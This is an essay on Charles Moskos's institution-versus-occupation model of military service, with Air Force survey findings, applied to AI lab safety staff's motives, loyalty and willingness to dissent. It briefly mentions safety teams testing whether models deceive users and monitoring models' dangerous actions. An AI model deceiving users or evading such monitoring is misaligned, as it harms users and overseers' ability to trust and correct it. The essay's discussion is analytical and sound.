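# Mission or pay: Moskos's institutional-occupational model applied to AI safety staff and their willingness to dissent

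## What did Charles Moskos mean by an institution and an occupation?

The institutional-occupational model is a theory in military sociology about why people serve in armed forces and how their reasons affect those forces. Charles Moskos, an American sociologist at Northwestern University, proposed it in the mid-1970s. He used "institution" to mean an organisation justified by values above self-interest, whose members see their work as a calling. He used "occupation" to mean one justified by the labour market, whose members work for pay and conditions. Moskos thought the American military was turning from an institution into an occupation, and he wanted to stop it.

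The model concerned only soldiers, but other organisations also ask their staff to believe in a mission while competing on pay to hire them. The companies that build the most capable AI models are a recent example, particularly with the staff they hire to make those models safe.

### The end of the draft and the quarrel with the economists

The United States stopped drafting men in 1973. In *The American Military*, Moskos called this a political decision by a government that was responding to middle-class anger over the draft and the Vietnam War and had no military plan for a better force. The draft had rested on an idea of what citizens owe their country. Local boards summoned young men, who served for very little pay. Many other men enlisted because of the draft. In *Air Force Magazine* (1978), Moskos cited an estimate that the draft had motivated about forty percent of Air Force and Navy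 "volunteers" in the peacetime years around 1960.

Without the draft, the services needed another reason for people to enlist, and the government's advisers proposed money. In 1970 the Gates Commission, which President Nixon had appointed to plan an all-volunteer force, argued for relying mainly on financial incentives in line with market conditions. A 1977 study from Rand, a research organisation that works closely with the Pentagon, likewise recommended tying military pay to supply and demand in the civilian economy.

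Moskos presented the opposing thesis at an Air Force Academy symposium in 1976 and published it the next year. It reached senior officers quickly. In an Air Force master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Institutional-Occupational Orientation Prediction Variables*, Hagemann (1978) traced General David Jones's interest to the symposium talk. Jones, by then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Congress he was alarmed that people were coming to see service as just another job.

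The people Moskos was arguing with were the economists who advised the Defense Department. Moskos (2001), in *What Ails the All-Volunteer Force*, a restatement of the thesis a generation later, attributed three assumptions to them:

- Cost-effectiveness analysis works as well for a military service as for a civilian firm.
- Military pay should come in cash as far as possible, because cash lets the labour market work efficiently.
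- Pay should follow differences in individual skill.

Moskos complained that these analysts studied the material side of military life because it was easy to measure, and then treated the rest as unimportant. In his view, an armed force consists of social relations, and its members do things that pay doesn't explain.

The dispute was about a recommendation by several government commissions to replace the military's mixture of basic pay, allowances and tax benefits with a single taxable salary, equal for married and single people. Moskos asked whether the form of pay matters even when its value stays the same. His example in Air Force Magazine was the commissary, the subsidised grocery shop on a base. If the government closed the commissaries and raised salaries by exactly what families had saved there, the families would be no poorer, but they would no longer shop every week among other military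 families in a shop that the service ran for them. Moskos thought that this habit helped bind people to the service, and that no cost study would measure its loss.

Moskos also had a policy to defend. *The Retransformation of Soldiers' Identities* (2023), an essay on military ethics, describes him as a staunch advocate of conscription. In *How to save the All-Volunteer Force*, Moskos (1980) reported that more than one in three service members were leaving before the end of their first enlistment, and that the Army Reserve and National Guard were some 125,000 people short. These figures fit the thesis that money recruits people without committing them, but they don't settle the question, because the economists could answer that the pay was still too low.

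### The two types compared

The table combines the 1978 and 2001 versions of the model.

| | Institution | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Values and norms; a purpose above self-interest | The marketplace; supply and demand |
| Breadth of duties | Diffuse: members do whatever the organisation needs | Limited: workers do what the contract requires |
| Basis of pay | Rank, seniority and need | Skill, at its market price |
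| Form of pay | Largely in kind or deferred: housing, food, uniforms, pension | Cash salary |
| Reference group | Vertical: others in the same organisation, above and below | Horizontal: others in the same trade, wherever they work |
| How members seek redress | Personally, from a superior | Collectively, through a trade union |

Legitimacy here means the reason an organisation gives for serving in it. "Duty, honor, country", the motto of the military academy at West Point, is an institutional reason. A recruiter who compares the starting wage with local factory work gives an occupational one.

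A traditional soldier's duties extend into much of his or her life. The soldier is on call twenty-four hours a day, moves house when ordered, lives under military law, and does jobs outside his or her specialty, such as kitchen duty. By the late 1970s, Hagemann noted, the Air Force was handing more and more of this extra work to civilian companies. Moskos saw contracting-out as a symptom of the occupational shift, and by 2001 he could cite a much larger case. Brown & Root, a logistics contractor, had done over $2 billion of business with the Army since 1992, and its employees were already in Kosovo when the first American troops arrived in 1999.

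The traditional military pay system gave a married sergeant more than a single one for the same work, because the married sergeant's family needed more. It provided much of the compensation as housing, food and uniforms, and deferred a large part until retirement. A civilian employer has little reason to do any of this. But even before the draft ended, the services made exceptions by paying supplements to doctors and highly skilled enlisted people, whom they could not otherwise recruit or keep.

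A worker's reference group is the people they compare themselves with and whose respect they want. In the institutional military, an Air Force programmer is an airman first and shares that identity with the cook and the colonel. In the occupational military, the same programmer has a horizontal reference group, made up of people who do similar work elsewhere, which makes it easy to notice when another employer pays better. Griesser (1977), in *Unionization of Uniformed Personnel in the United States Air Force*, another Air Force master's thesis, compared such a programmer with a civilian counterpart at IBM or Honeywell, and military transport pilots with airline pilots. Griesser reported that the Air Force kept few of its enlisted computer technicians.

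### What happened to military pay

In the 1978 article, Moskos supported the thesis with figures on how far pay had moved toward the market. Between 1952 and 1964, pay for the first two years of service did not rise, because the government had conscripts and did not need to raise it. From 1964 to 1976, recruit pay rose by 193 percent after inflation, compared with ten percent for the average unskilled labourer.

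The 2001 restatement compared military pay over a longer period. In 1964 the military spent $29,140 a year, in 1999 dollars, on each active-duty member, counting direct manpower costs, family housing and personnel support. In 1999 it spent $63,812. In 2000 a private received $23,666 in basic pay and allowances for food and housing, while a master sergeant with 26 years of service received $56,868. The master sergeant therefore earned about 2.4 times as much as the private, which Moskos rounded to double, compared with seven times as much in the draft era.

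Moskos called this compression one of the most significant developments of the all-volunteer force, though seldom discussed. A plausible reading, which goes a little beyond the text, is that it moved much of the reward for soldiering to the start of a career. When a master sergeant earns seven times a private's pay, most of the reward comes later, and a soldier gets it only by staying and being promoted. At 2.4 to one, far more of it comes at the start, as it must when a service competes with civilian employers for eighteen-year-olds. Still, the military of 2000 continued to set pay mainly by rank and length of service, which is the institutional method.

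Moskos expected this mixture. He wrote in 2001 that both elements "have been and always will be present in the military system", and that labelling a force as one or the other misrepresents it. Institution and occupation are pure types, deliberately simplified extremes that help an analyst see which way an organisation is moving. Moskos did not think the movement was inevitable, since Congress or the services could reverse it by changing how they paid people. Later researchers tested the model on soldiers with mixed results, and critics objected that it conflates the character of an organisation with the attitudes of its members.

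### The profession as a third type

Moskos's 1977 article, *The All-Volunteer Military: Calling, Profession, or Occupation?*, had a third category, the profession. The "calling" in the title is what he elsewhere called the institution. In Griesser's summary, written while the argument was new, a profession draws its legitimacy from an ethic of service and from specialised expertise acquired through long training, and it centres on the task itself. Doctors and lawyers usually practise for life, partly because they put so much into their training, and they can take their skills from one employer to another.

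Professionals take their complaints to a professional association, such as the American Medical Association, which has a strong influence over how its members practise. Unlike a union, which bargains over what members receive for their work, a professional association can also take a position on how they should do it.

Moskos did not think the military fitted the model of a profession, although many career officers like to call themselves professionals, and later versions of his argument contrasted only the institution and the occupation. Omitting the profession may matter little when the model is applied to soldiers, but the profession could be the most useful type for understanding highly trained specialists who can change employers.

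### What the model implies about dissent

Moskos's definitions include how people handle complaints. In the 1978 article, members of an institution do not organise into interest groups. Someone with a grievance goes "one-on-one" to a superior, trusting that the institution will take care of its own. Workers in an occupation expect a say in their pay and conditions, and commonly express their interests through a trade union. The 1977 definitions, which Hagemann reproduced, already associated institutions with complete trust in leaders and occupations with the advancement of group interests through trade unionism.

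Unions in the armed forces were a real possibility at the time. Griesser recorded efforts to organise enlisted crew members of a reserve wing at McGuire Air Force Base, and the American Federation of Government Employees' interest in military pay. Moskos regarded this as a natural result of the new system, because a government that tells soldiers they serve for a wage should expect them to bargain over it. At a seminar in March 1977, he also pointed to officers' lawsuits over staff reductions, which suggested that they no longer trusted the service to treat them fairly.

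In 1977 the Department of Defense issued a directive that forbade unions to bargain collectively or take job action on military installations. Moskos doubted that this would settle the matter, and warned in Air Force Magazine that outlawing unions altogether might push organisers toward groups that were more political and saw themselves as heirs of the Vietnam-era soldiers' protest movement.

That warning exposes a limit in the model. Almost everything Moskos wrote about redress concerns how the organisation treats its members in pay, benefits and job security. The Vietnam protesters objected to what the organisation was doing, and neither a private word with a superior nor a wage negotiation is an obvious remedy for that. The model also doesn't account for devoted members who conclude that the institution has abandoned its purpose. When the Swiss Armed Forces turned toward supporting civilian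 authorities at home in 2004, some career soldiers resigned because they had joined to defend the country, according to *The Retransformation of Soldiers’ Identities*. They left out of commitment to the mission, which is not what one would expect of members with "complete trust in leaders".

The model predicts that members of an institution will object privately, one at a time and up the chain of command, while members of an occupation will object together and in the open. The definitions do not establish which group will object more often or sacrifice more by doing so.

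### The work of AI safety staff

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its safety staff are the employees whose main task is to study, measure or reduce the risks of those models. Some test a new model before release to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. Others develop training methods meant to make models behave as their developers intend, examine a model's internal workings for signs of what it is computing, or build systems that watch for misuse and for dangerous actions by the model itself. Still others write the company's safety policies and the reports that accompany new models. Much of this is ordinary technical research that requires many of the same skills as making models more capable. But a bad test result can be a reason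 to delay or restrict a product, so safety staff may have to report findings that cost their employer money.

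## Did the distinction hold up when it was tested on soldiers?

Most of Moskos's evidence came from pay scales, contracts and commission reports. It showed how the services treated their members, but not whether the members differed in the way the model implies. To explain why one member of an AI safety staff stays and another leaves, the model has to distinguish between individuals. Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school in Ohio, began looking for such differences almost as soon as Moskos proposed the model.

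### Eight questions

General Jones had asked a study group to find ways of strengthening commitment in the Air Force. Three of its members, Michael Stahl, Roger Manley and Charles McNichols, found Moskos's model appealing and needed a way to measure it. In *Operationalizing the Moskos institution-occupation model* (1978), they adapted an older idea from the sociologist Alvin Gouldner. In 1957 Gouldner had divided employees into "locals", who identify with the organisation that employs them, and "cosmopolitans", who identify with an outside group such as their profession. Lewis (1978), in *Expectancy Theory as a Predictive Model of Career Intent, Job Satisfaction*, gave the example of an engineer in uniform, who is a cosmopolitan if he thinks of himself first as an engineer and a local if he thinks of himself first as an Air Force officer.

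The three researchers wrote eight questions for a 1977 survey on the quality of Air Force life, which 10,687 members returned. Four questions made up an institution score and four an occupation score. The table lists the opinions that raise each score.

| Institution score (4 to 24) | Occupation score (4 to 20) |
|---|---|
| Members should care more about the mission and less about personal concerns | I could easily find a comparable job in private industry |
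| More members should have a genuine concern for national security | An Air Force base is not a desirable place to live |
| Discipline is too lenient | The Air Force demands too many activities unrelated to my job |
| Members at lower levels need more supervision | People get fairer treatment in civilian life |

These are imperfect measures of what Moskos had in mind. The institution questions mostly ask whether other people should be more devoted and better disciplined, and none asks what the respondent would give up. The occupation questions measure discontent with the Air Force and confidence about finding other work, so respondents could score high without saying that they served for the money. The questions also capture little of Gouldner's idea, since none asks whose respect the respondent wants. A sergeant who believed deeply in the mission, disliked living on base and had a trade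 that civilian firms needed would get a fairly high occupation score.

Still, the questions fell into two groups. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds sets of questions that people tend to answer in a related way. Each question was strongly related to its own group and only weakly to the other.

More importantly, Stahl and colleagues found a correlation of −.25 between the two scores. A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1. If institution and occupation were opposite ends of one line, the correlation should be close to −1. Squaring −.25 gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, about six percent. A score based on four questions is imprecise, and imprecision pulls correlations toward zero, so the true relation is probably stronger. But the imprecision is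 not nearly large enough to make a correlation of −1 appear as −.25.

One person can therefore score high on both institution and occupation, though few did. Hagemann counted the people who scored about one standard deviation or more above average on each, and found 102 in a sample of 10,665. If the scores were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about one person in forty would have done so, or more than 250 people. Hagemann also reported a study by a Lieutenant Colonel Paxton of 224 officers at two senior military colleges. The Marines had the highest institution scores and the lowest occupation scores, as their reputation would suggest, while the Air Force officers at one of the colleges were relatively high on both.

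### Who scored high

Hagemann's thesis used the same survey to find what predicts each score, starting with eleven hypotheses about differences between groups. Several plausible ones failed. Young officers from the service academies, where cadets spend years absorbing the institution's values, scored 15.0 on the institution scale, against 14.9 for other young officers. Members of combat commands scored almost the same as members of support commands. Officers with an aeronautical rating, such as pilots, were less institutional than other officers in three of the six years-of-service groups.

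Friendships predicted the occupation score better. Members who said that more than 60 percent of their friends were civilians averaged 13.1, against 12.2 for the rest, a difference of less than one point on a scale that spans sixteen. The difference appeared among both officers and enlisted people at almost every length of service. This fits Moskos's idea that people judge their job by comparison with a reference group, but causation could also run the other way, with members who have soured on the Air Force seeking friends outside it.

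Hagemann then looked for the answers to other survey questions that best predicted each score. For the institution score, these were opinions that the Air Force was too lax in enforcing its rules on personal appearance and respect for supervisors. For the occupation score, they were dissatisfaction with the fairness of promotions and assignments, and a belief that civilians earned more. A handful of answers accounted for a little under 30 percent of the variation in each score across the whole sample.

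The predictors overlap with the scores, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Someone who has said that discipline is too lenient will probably also say that supervisors get too little respect. The fairness question includes the phrase "an even break", which is nearly the wording of one of the occupation questions. The comparison of military with civilian pay is more informative, because it is close to the market reasoning Moskos described and none of the four occupation questions is about pay alone.

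The institution score also rose with length of service. Enlisted members averaged 14.3 in their first five years and 18.0 after twenty-one to twenty-five years. Long service may make people more institutional, or the less institutional ones may leave. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but if the second is right, people with high institution scores should be more likely to say they mean to stay.

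### The intention to stay

In the survey of the whole Air Force, the intention to make a career there correlated .36 with the institution score and −.39 with the occupation score. Together the two scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in career intention, which is a good result for scores based on eight questions about other subjects.

In the Air Force, officers' stated intentions to stay or leave were a fair guide to what they later did. Lewis cited a 1971 study by Shenk and Wilbourn that followed junior officers for five years. It found that 89 percent of those who had said they would stay did stay, and 95 percent of those who had said they would leave left.

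Lewis studied Air Force scientists and engineers, the military group that most resembles the research staff of an AI lab. The Air Force was short of engineers in 1978. It had filled 86 percent of its posts for development engineers and expected to fill only half by 1980, because civilian firms were competing for a shrinking number of graduates. Lewis mailed a questionnaire to scientists and engineers on bases across the country, most of them early in their careers, and analysed 617 replies.

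The questionnaire tested expectancy theory, a psychological account of choice from the 1960s. According to the theory, people prefer the career that they expect to bring them more of what they want. Lewis listed twenty possible outcomes of a career, such as a high salary, interesting work, frequent moves and the approval of one's family. The officers rated how much they wanted each outcome and how far they associated it with an Air Force career and with a civilian one. Lewis then calculated the attractiveness of each career:

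$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{20} V_k I_{jk}$$

Here $V_k$ is how much the officer wants outcome $k$, and $I_{jk}$ is how strongly the officer associates that outcome with career $j$. Unpleasant outcomes have a negative $V_k$ and lower the total. On average, the officers gave a civilian career 118 points and the Air Force 3. The gap between an officer's two totals correlated at .52 with the intention to stay, and at .73 among those with three to four years of service, many of whom would soon have to decide whether to stay.

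Lewis also included the eight questions on institution and occupation. The two scores were again weakly correlated (−.20). The table shows how each score was related to the intention to stay, with the whole Air Force in the first row.

| Group | Institution score | Occupation score |
|---|---|---|
| All members (Stahl and colleagues) | .36 | −.39 |
| Scientists and engineers, 2 to 3 years' service (Lewis) | .14 (not significant) | −.46 |
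| Scientists and engineers, 3 to 4 years' service | .16 (not significant) | −.61 |
| Scientists and engineers, over 4 years' service | .20 | −.38 |

Among officers in their first two years, the institution score still predicted the intention to stay about as well as it did in the Air Force at large, with correlations of .35 and .32. After that it predicted little. The occupation score accounted for more than a third of the variation in that intention among officers with three to four years of service. An experienced engineer's view of life outside the Air Force therefore predicted whether he intended to stay much better than his opinions about discipline and national security did.

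Some of this strength comes from the questions themselves. Two of the four occupation questions ask whether the respondent could get a comparable job elsewhere and would be treated more fairly there, and anyone who answers yes to both has nearly said that he is thinking of leaving. Stahl helped write the eight questions and supervised both theses, and Hagemann reanalysed the survey that Stahl's team had used, so these are not three separate confirmations of the model.

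### Were the engineers pay-driven?

Lewis concluded that self-interest influenced the career decisions of Air Force scientists and engineers "to a measurable degree". Hagemann's figures weakly support this. Officers in research, science and engineering averaged 12.3 on the occupation score, compared with 12.0 for other officers, and the few with doctorates averaged 13.7.

The conclusion depends on what counts as self-interest. In expectancy theory, anything a person wants counts, including work that feels worthwhile. Across Lewis's whole sample, the outcome that best predicted the intention to stay was a feeling of accomplishment and self-fulfilment. Nearly all the officers wanted this very much, and they thought a civilian job was more likely to provide it. But among officers in their first year, the prospect of high civilian pay was the second-best predictor of the intention to leave.

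The occupation score had little to do with money. Lewis found that its best predictor was whether the officer expected the Air Force to use his training and abilities, followed by the autonomy he expected in a civilian job and the chance of personal growth in the Air Force. Pay for good performance came eighth, and high salary did not make the list. The statistical procedure chose from forty overlapping candidates, so the exact order may partly reflect chance. But if high scorers had mainly wanted money, salary should have appeared somewhere on the list.

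These engineers seem to have wanted to practise their profession well. The eight questions did not measure that wish, so an engineer whom the Air Force had given trivial work would score as occupational, as would a colleague who wanted a bigger salary.

### The missing profession

Morris Janowitz, whose 1960 book *The Professional Soldier* had shaped the sociology of the American military, objected at the start that a choice between institution and occupation neglects the profession. His reply appeared in the same issue of *Armed Forces and Society* as Moskos's article, in November 1977. The Air Force researchers tested the version without Moskos's third type, and Lewis's results suggest that the omission made the model a poorer fit for technical specialists.

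Janowitz had also anticipated the finding that the two scores were only weakly related. He wrote in 1971, before Moskos proposed the model, that civilian professions were penetrating the military but that this was not a "zero sum" game. He thought the armed forces could take part in the larger society and still keep their autonomy, special competence and cohesion. Stahl's team cited this passage to explain their result.

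In a 1986 article on how to measure the change Moskos had described, the military sociologist David Segal argued that the institutional and occupational orientations are separate scales and that one person can be high on both. The Air Force figures support him, although such people were uncommon.

Moskos updated the thesis in the same volume of the journal and restated it in 2001, by which time he thought the trends he had described in 1977 were even more pronounced. He repeated that every real force mixes the two types. He also wrote that his subject was "the military as a social organization", which is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because a survey of attitudes can't refute a claim about how a service pays and houses its people. *How 'unique' should the military be?* (1990), a review of writing on armed forces, likewise distinguishes the subjective side of military life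 from the structure of military organisations. A service could move to market pay while its members remained as devoted as before.

But neither point addresses Segal's objection. Every force could be a mixture and still lie on a single line, where becoming more occupational means becoming less institutional. Moskos still wrote as if there were a single line in 2001, when he described the American military as "moving away from" one format and toward the other. If the scales are separate, a force can become more occupational without becoming less institutional.

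The German armed forces may be an example of institutional and occupational features coexisting. *Flip the Coin*, a 2018 conference paper, describes how German officers have combined military training with an academic education since the 1970s, which gives them two professional qualifications. Non-commissioned officers learn a civilian trade. Most German soldiers have to leave after a fixed period, so they need a civilian qualification. Studies of how these soldiers see themselves find both institutional and occupational features. Many German commentators welcomed the occupational features as a sign that the military had become properly democratic, whereas Moskos saw a loss. The German case does not establish that the institutional features remained as strong after the occupational ones were added.

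Applying the model outside the military means asking separately how much each person cares about the organisation's purpose and how good their alternatives look. In the Air Force survey, each score accounted for roughly 13 to 15 percent of the variation in the intention to stay, and one score did little to predict the other.

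## How does the distinction carry over to safety staff at an AI lab?

No published study appears to apply Moskos's model to an AI lab or any other technology firm. The nearest work uses other frameworks. *Managers as lazy, stupid careerists?*, an ethnography of software engineers at five European and American companies, found that the engineers mostly thought of a career as development within their occupation. *From fun-lovers to institutionalists* (2021) reported four types of occupational culture among 496 IT workers in New Zealand. Neither examines how a sense of mission affects who stays and who objects. The comparison below therefore extends Moskos's definitions to a case he never considered, and its predictions are untested.

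Most of the examples come from Anthropic, which has long tried to distinguish itself from competitors by focusing on safety. It probably has the best claim of any frontier lab to be an institution, so where it looks like an occupation, the others probably do too.

### A frontier lab on Moskos's six rows

On the source of legitimacy, Anthropic presents itself as an institution. Its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". The company is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*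 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that companies don't usually give when selling stock.

Still, a duty to balance two things is weaker than a duty to put one of them first. From a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Its shares were trading by 20 November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News expected the new pressure for profits to test the company's commitment.

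Anthropic's staff also have broad duties, as in Moskos's institutional model, but those duties stay within the job. The company tells applicants that everyone contributes "regardless of role", and that engineers do a lot of research and researchers a lot of engineering. It doesn't send researchers to live in another country or put them on kitchen duty, as a military can do with soldiers. Plenty of small firms with no mission also expect people to do whatever needs doing.

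The basis of pay is harder to classify. Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level and refuses to negotiate it. When Meta offered some of its staff enormous sums in 2025, Anthropic would not match them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that one person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). This reasoning resembles that behind military pay, although an army also pays for length of service and family need, while Anthropic's levels presumably reflect skill. The market also determines how much each level pays. Anthropic has advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for one grade of software engineer (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). So Anthropic divides pay among colleagues somewhat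 as an institution would, but sets the overall amount as an occupation would.

Moskos's row on the form of pay is misleading when applied to Anthropic. The table lists pay in kind and deferred pay as institutional features, and Anthropic offers both. It provides meals, long parental leave and various stipends, and it pays partly in shares, which typically vest over several years. But the value of shares, unlike that of a military pension, depends on the company's commercial success, so a safety researcher who holds them has a personal stake in a launch that he or she may have to advise against. Shares are also less effective than a pension at keeping staff, because a rival can compensate recruits for the shares they give up. Meta's offers in 2025 included such compensation, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

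Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity, up to a quarter of their equity grant. Moskos's table has no counterpart to this benefit, which is very valuable, but only to employees who want to give money away.

Safety researchers probably have a horizontal reference group, made up of peers outside their own lab. People at other labs, universities and nonprofits read their papers and can judge the work better than most of the researchers' own colleagues can. Moskos expected horizontal comparison to make people think about wages, but it could affect safety researchers differently. Their peers include people who earn much less at nonprofits, and some who think nobody should work at a frontier lab. Researchers who compare themselves with these peers may feel overpaid or compromised.

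On redress, Anthropic's recruitment page describes a "high-trust" organisation whose members assume good intentions when they disagree, which is close to Moskos's institution. The company has also created a special class of shares for employees, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. This voting power fits neither of Moskos's forms of redress, a private word with a superior or a trade union. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggested that lab staff go further and demand elected board members or works councils, which advise management on behalf of employees. It also argued that they had barely begun to use their collective power. AI safety has no professional association with authority close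 to that of the American Medical Association.

### Where a lab is not like an army

American soldiers take an oath and sign up for a fixed number of years, and military law punishes those who desert. Many leave early, but they need the service to release them. A soldier who comes to object to the work may be able to leave legally as a conscientious objector. In Germany, where all soldiers are now volunteers, the number of objectors rose from 209 in 2021 to 951 in 2022, according to *The Retransformation of Soldiers’ Identities*. A safety researcher can resign without anyone's approval and without giving a reason, and may be working for a rival within weeks.

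This changes what an observer can infer when someone stays or leaves. A soldier in the middle of an enlistment may be there only because the law requires it, whereas a researcher who stays has in some sense chosen to, though unvested shares may have influenced the choice. Because leaving is easy, people who disagree with a lab may go without complaining first, so a lack of internal objections is poor evidence of agreement.

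Soldiers also serve a state. They can't take their skills to a competing army that defends the same country, so a soldier who quits usually gives up the mission too. A safety researcher who quits can go on working to reduce AI risk at another lab, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. A state also has a claim on its soldiers that a company doesn't have on its employees, however important the company's purpose. In a passage quoted by DVIDS, a military news service, Moskos and the sociologist John Sibley Butler wrote that military service assumes "the welfare of the whole supersedes individual rights".

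Armies and AI labs also acquire committed members differently. An army takes in civilians and tries to change them. Hagemann cited military administrators whose goals for basic training included replacing individual gratification with group goals and instilling "unquestioning acceptance of authority". Anthropic also works on its culture, and Amodei spends 40 percent of his time on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*. But the company relies heavily on selection, and it interviews every candidate about values. Many safety researchers cared about AI risk before any lab hired them, so the lab did not give them their mission and can't easily change it.

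The main difficulty in applying the model is that a safety researcher's mission is to reduce the risks of AI, while the lab's is to build advanced AI responsibly. In an army, the government sets the mission and a devoted soldier carries it out, so Moskos could mostly treat devotion to the mission and devotion to the service as the same thing. There are exceptions, such as the Swiss officers who resigned when their army changed its role.

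One argument connecting the two missions is that someone is going to build these systems, so it is better that careful people be among the first, and those people need revenue and strong models to stay there. A researcher who accepts this argument can serve both missions at once, but will find them opposed after losing faith in it, even if his or her values haven't changed. Many things could prompt such a change of mind. For example, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and noted that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Some safety researchers consider closing the loop the most dangerous thing a lab could attempt.

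"Mission-driven" is therefore an ambiguous description of safety staff. It could mean someone who will defend the lab's decisions or someone who will fight them, and Moskos's model can't distinguish the two because both serve a purpose above self-interest.

### Motive and loyalty

A second question removes the ambiguity. Moskos's question is whether a person works mainly for a purpose or for money and career. The second, which is close to Gouldner's distinction between locals and cosmopolitans, is whether the person is more attached to the lab or to the wider field of AI risk. In practice, motive is what someone would give up to keep doing the work, and loyalty is whose judgement they would trust if the lab and respected outsiders disagreed. The grid formed by these two questions is new, and the employees in it are invented.

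| | Loyal to the lab | Loyal to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven | An early employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities. She believes that a careful company at the frontier is the best hope available, and when outsiders criticise a launch she assumes that they lack the facts. | A researcher who came from a nonprofit to study the internal workings of large models. He sees the lab as the place that has the models, and most of his friends work on AI risk elsewhere. |
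| Pay-driven | A manager of a safety team who previously worked at a cloud-computing company. She wants to rise with a successful firm and has several years of shares still to vest. | A specialist in attacking models to find their weaknesses. He changes labs every two years for better pay, and his price depends on his reputation among other specialists. |

The specialist can work for money and still be loyal to his field. His standing with his peers is his main asset, which gives him a selfish reason to be honest. He resembles Moskos's professional.

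### What each employee should do

An outside job offer would show both what motivates each employee and how loyal they are. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't persuade the two mission-driven employees, the tester and the researcher from the nonprofit, to leave. The tester would probably also distrust a rival's purposes, but the researcher might well leave, even for less pay, if he could reduce more risk elsewhere. The manager would probably compare the offer with her salary, her prospects and her unvested shares. The specialist has the least reason to stay.

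Motive should matter more for internal objections. Objecting takes effort and can annoy the people who decide on promotions, so someone who works for pay needs a particular reason to object. Both mission-driven employees already have a reason. The tester is likely to go privately to a superior, as Moskos expected of members of an institution, while the researcher is more likely to involve colleagues.

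Public dissent should require both a motive strong enough to outweigh what the person would lose by speaking out and an audience whose respect makes up for losing the lab's. Only the researcher from the nonprofit has both. The tester has the motive, but she would feel that going public harmed the cause. If she decides that the lab has abandoned its purpose, though, she loses that reason for restraint and may become a harsher critic than someone who never trusted the lab.

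| Employee | Higher outside offer | Internal objection | Public dissent | Launch he or she thinks unsafe | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven, loyal to the lab (the tester) | Declines, even if the lab does not match it | Often, in private | Rare while she trusts the leaders | Argues for delay, then accepts the decision | People like her often leave for money, or attack the lab in public while still trusting its leaders |
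| Mission-driven, loyal to the field (the researcher) | Ignores the money; moves if the new job would reduce more risk | Often, with colleagues | The most likely of the four | Presses for delay; if that fails, resigns and explains why | People like him keep quiet about such launches as often as pay-driven colleagues do |
| Pay-driven, loyal to the lab (the manager) | Stays if the lab matches it or her unvested shares are worth more | Seldom, unless her job requires it | Almost never | Delivers the required tests and leaves the decision to others | People like her repeatedly object at a cost to their own pay or promotion |
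| Pay-driven, loyal to the field (the specialist) | Takes the best offer | When a decision would embarrass him before his peers | Rare alone; possible alongside many peers | Records the finding accurately and looks for another job | People like him sign reports that their peers would call misleading, or go public alone at a high cost |

These claims describe tendencies, so one surprising resignation would not refute them, but some patterns would refute the whole grid. If mission-driven people dissented in public equally often regardless of where their loyalty lay, loyalty would add nothing, and Moskos's single contrast would be enough. Motive would add nothing if people loyal to the field behaved the same whether they worked for purpose or for pay.

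A fair test also has to place people in the grid before they act. Otherwise an observer could see someone resign in protest, infer from the resignation that this person was mission-driven and loyal to the field, and then count the same resignation as support for the theory, which is circular. Earlier choices would be better evidence, such as taking a pay cut to join or promising shares to charity before they could be sold. Researchers could also adapt Hagemann's question about friends by asking how many of an employee's friends work on AI risk outside the lab.

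### Objections to the grid

An employee's place on the grid can change. A researcher may join out of concern about AI, buy an expensive house, and find five years later that he can't afford to leave. Another may come for the salary and become alarmed by what she sees in testing. The lab can change too, so that an employee who has stayed the same no longer trusts it. If these changes are slow, yearly measurements could track them. But if people typically switch loyalty in the last few weeks before they resign, the grid would describe resignations accurately but be useless for predicting them.

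Stated motives are also unreliable, and hiring gives people a reason to misstate them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's interview about values includes a question on mission and money. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate admitted online that they had said this would not make them happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The preferred answer is now public knowledge, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so even Anthropic may not be sure that its interview reveals why people join.

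People can also deceive themselves about their motives. Someone whose shares are worth millions has a strong incentive to believe that the lab's success is good for the world. They would sincerely report being mission-driven and loyal to the lab, and would behave like the tester on most of the table by staying, objecting in private and accepting the launch. The difference should appear only when the mission and their financial interest no longer favor the same choice, for instance after they have sold their vested shares, or when a safety decision would clearly lower the shares' value.

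Observing what people do, instead of asking them why, gives only limited evidence of their motives. In the mid-1990s the number of American junior officers who left after their first term rose by half, and the usual explanation was that civilian employers paid better. Moskos pointed out that officers were about as satisfied with their pay in 1998 (56 percent) as in 1988 (57 percent). He accepted the argument of Leonard Wong, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, that they were unhappy with the military as a social organisation. Similarly, a safety researcher who moves to a better-paid job may not have moved for the pay.

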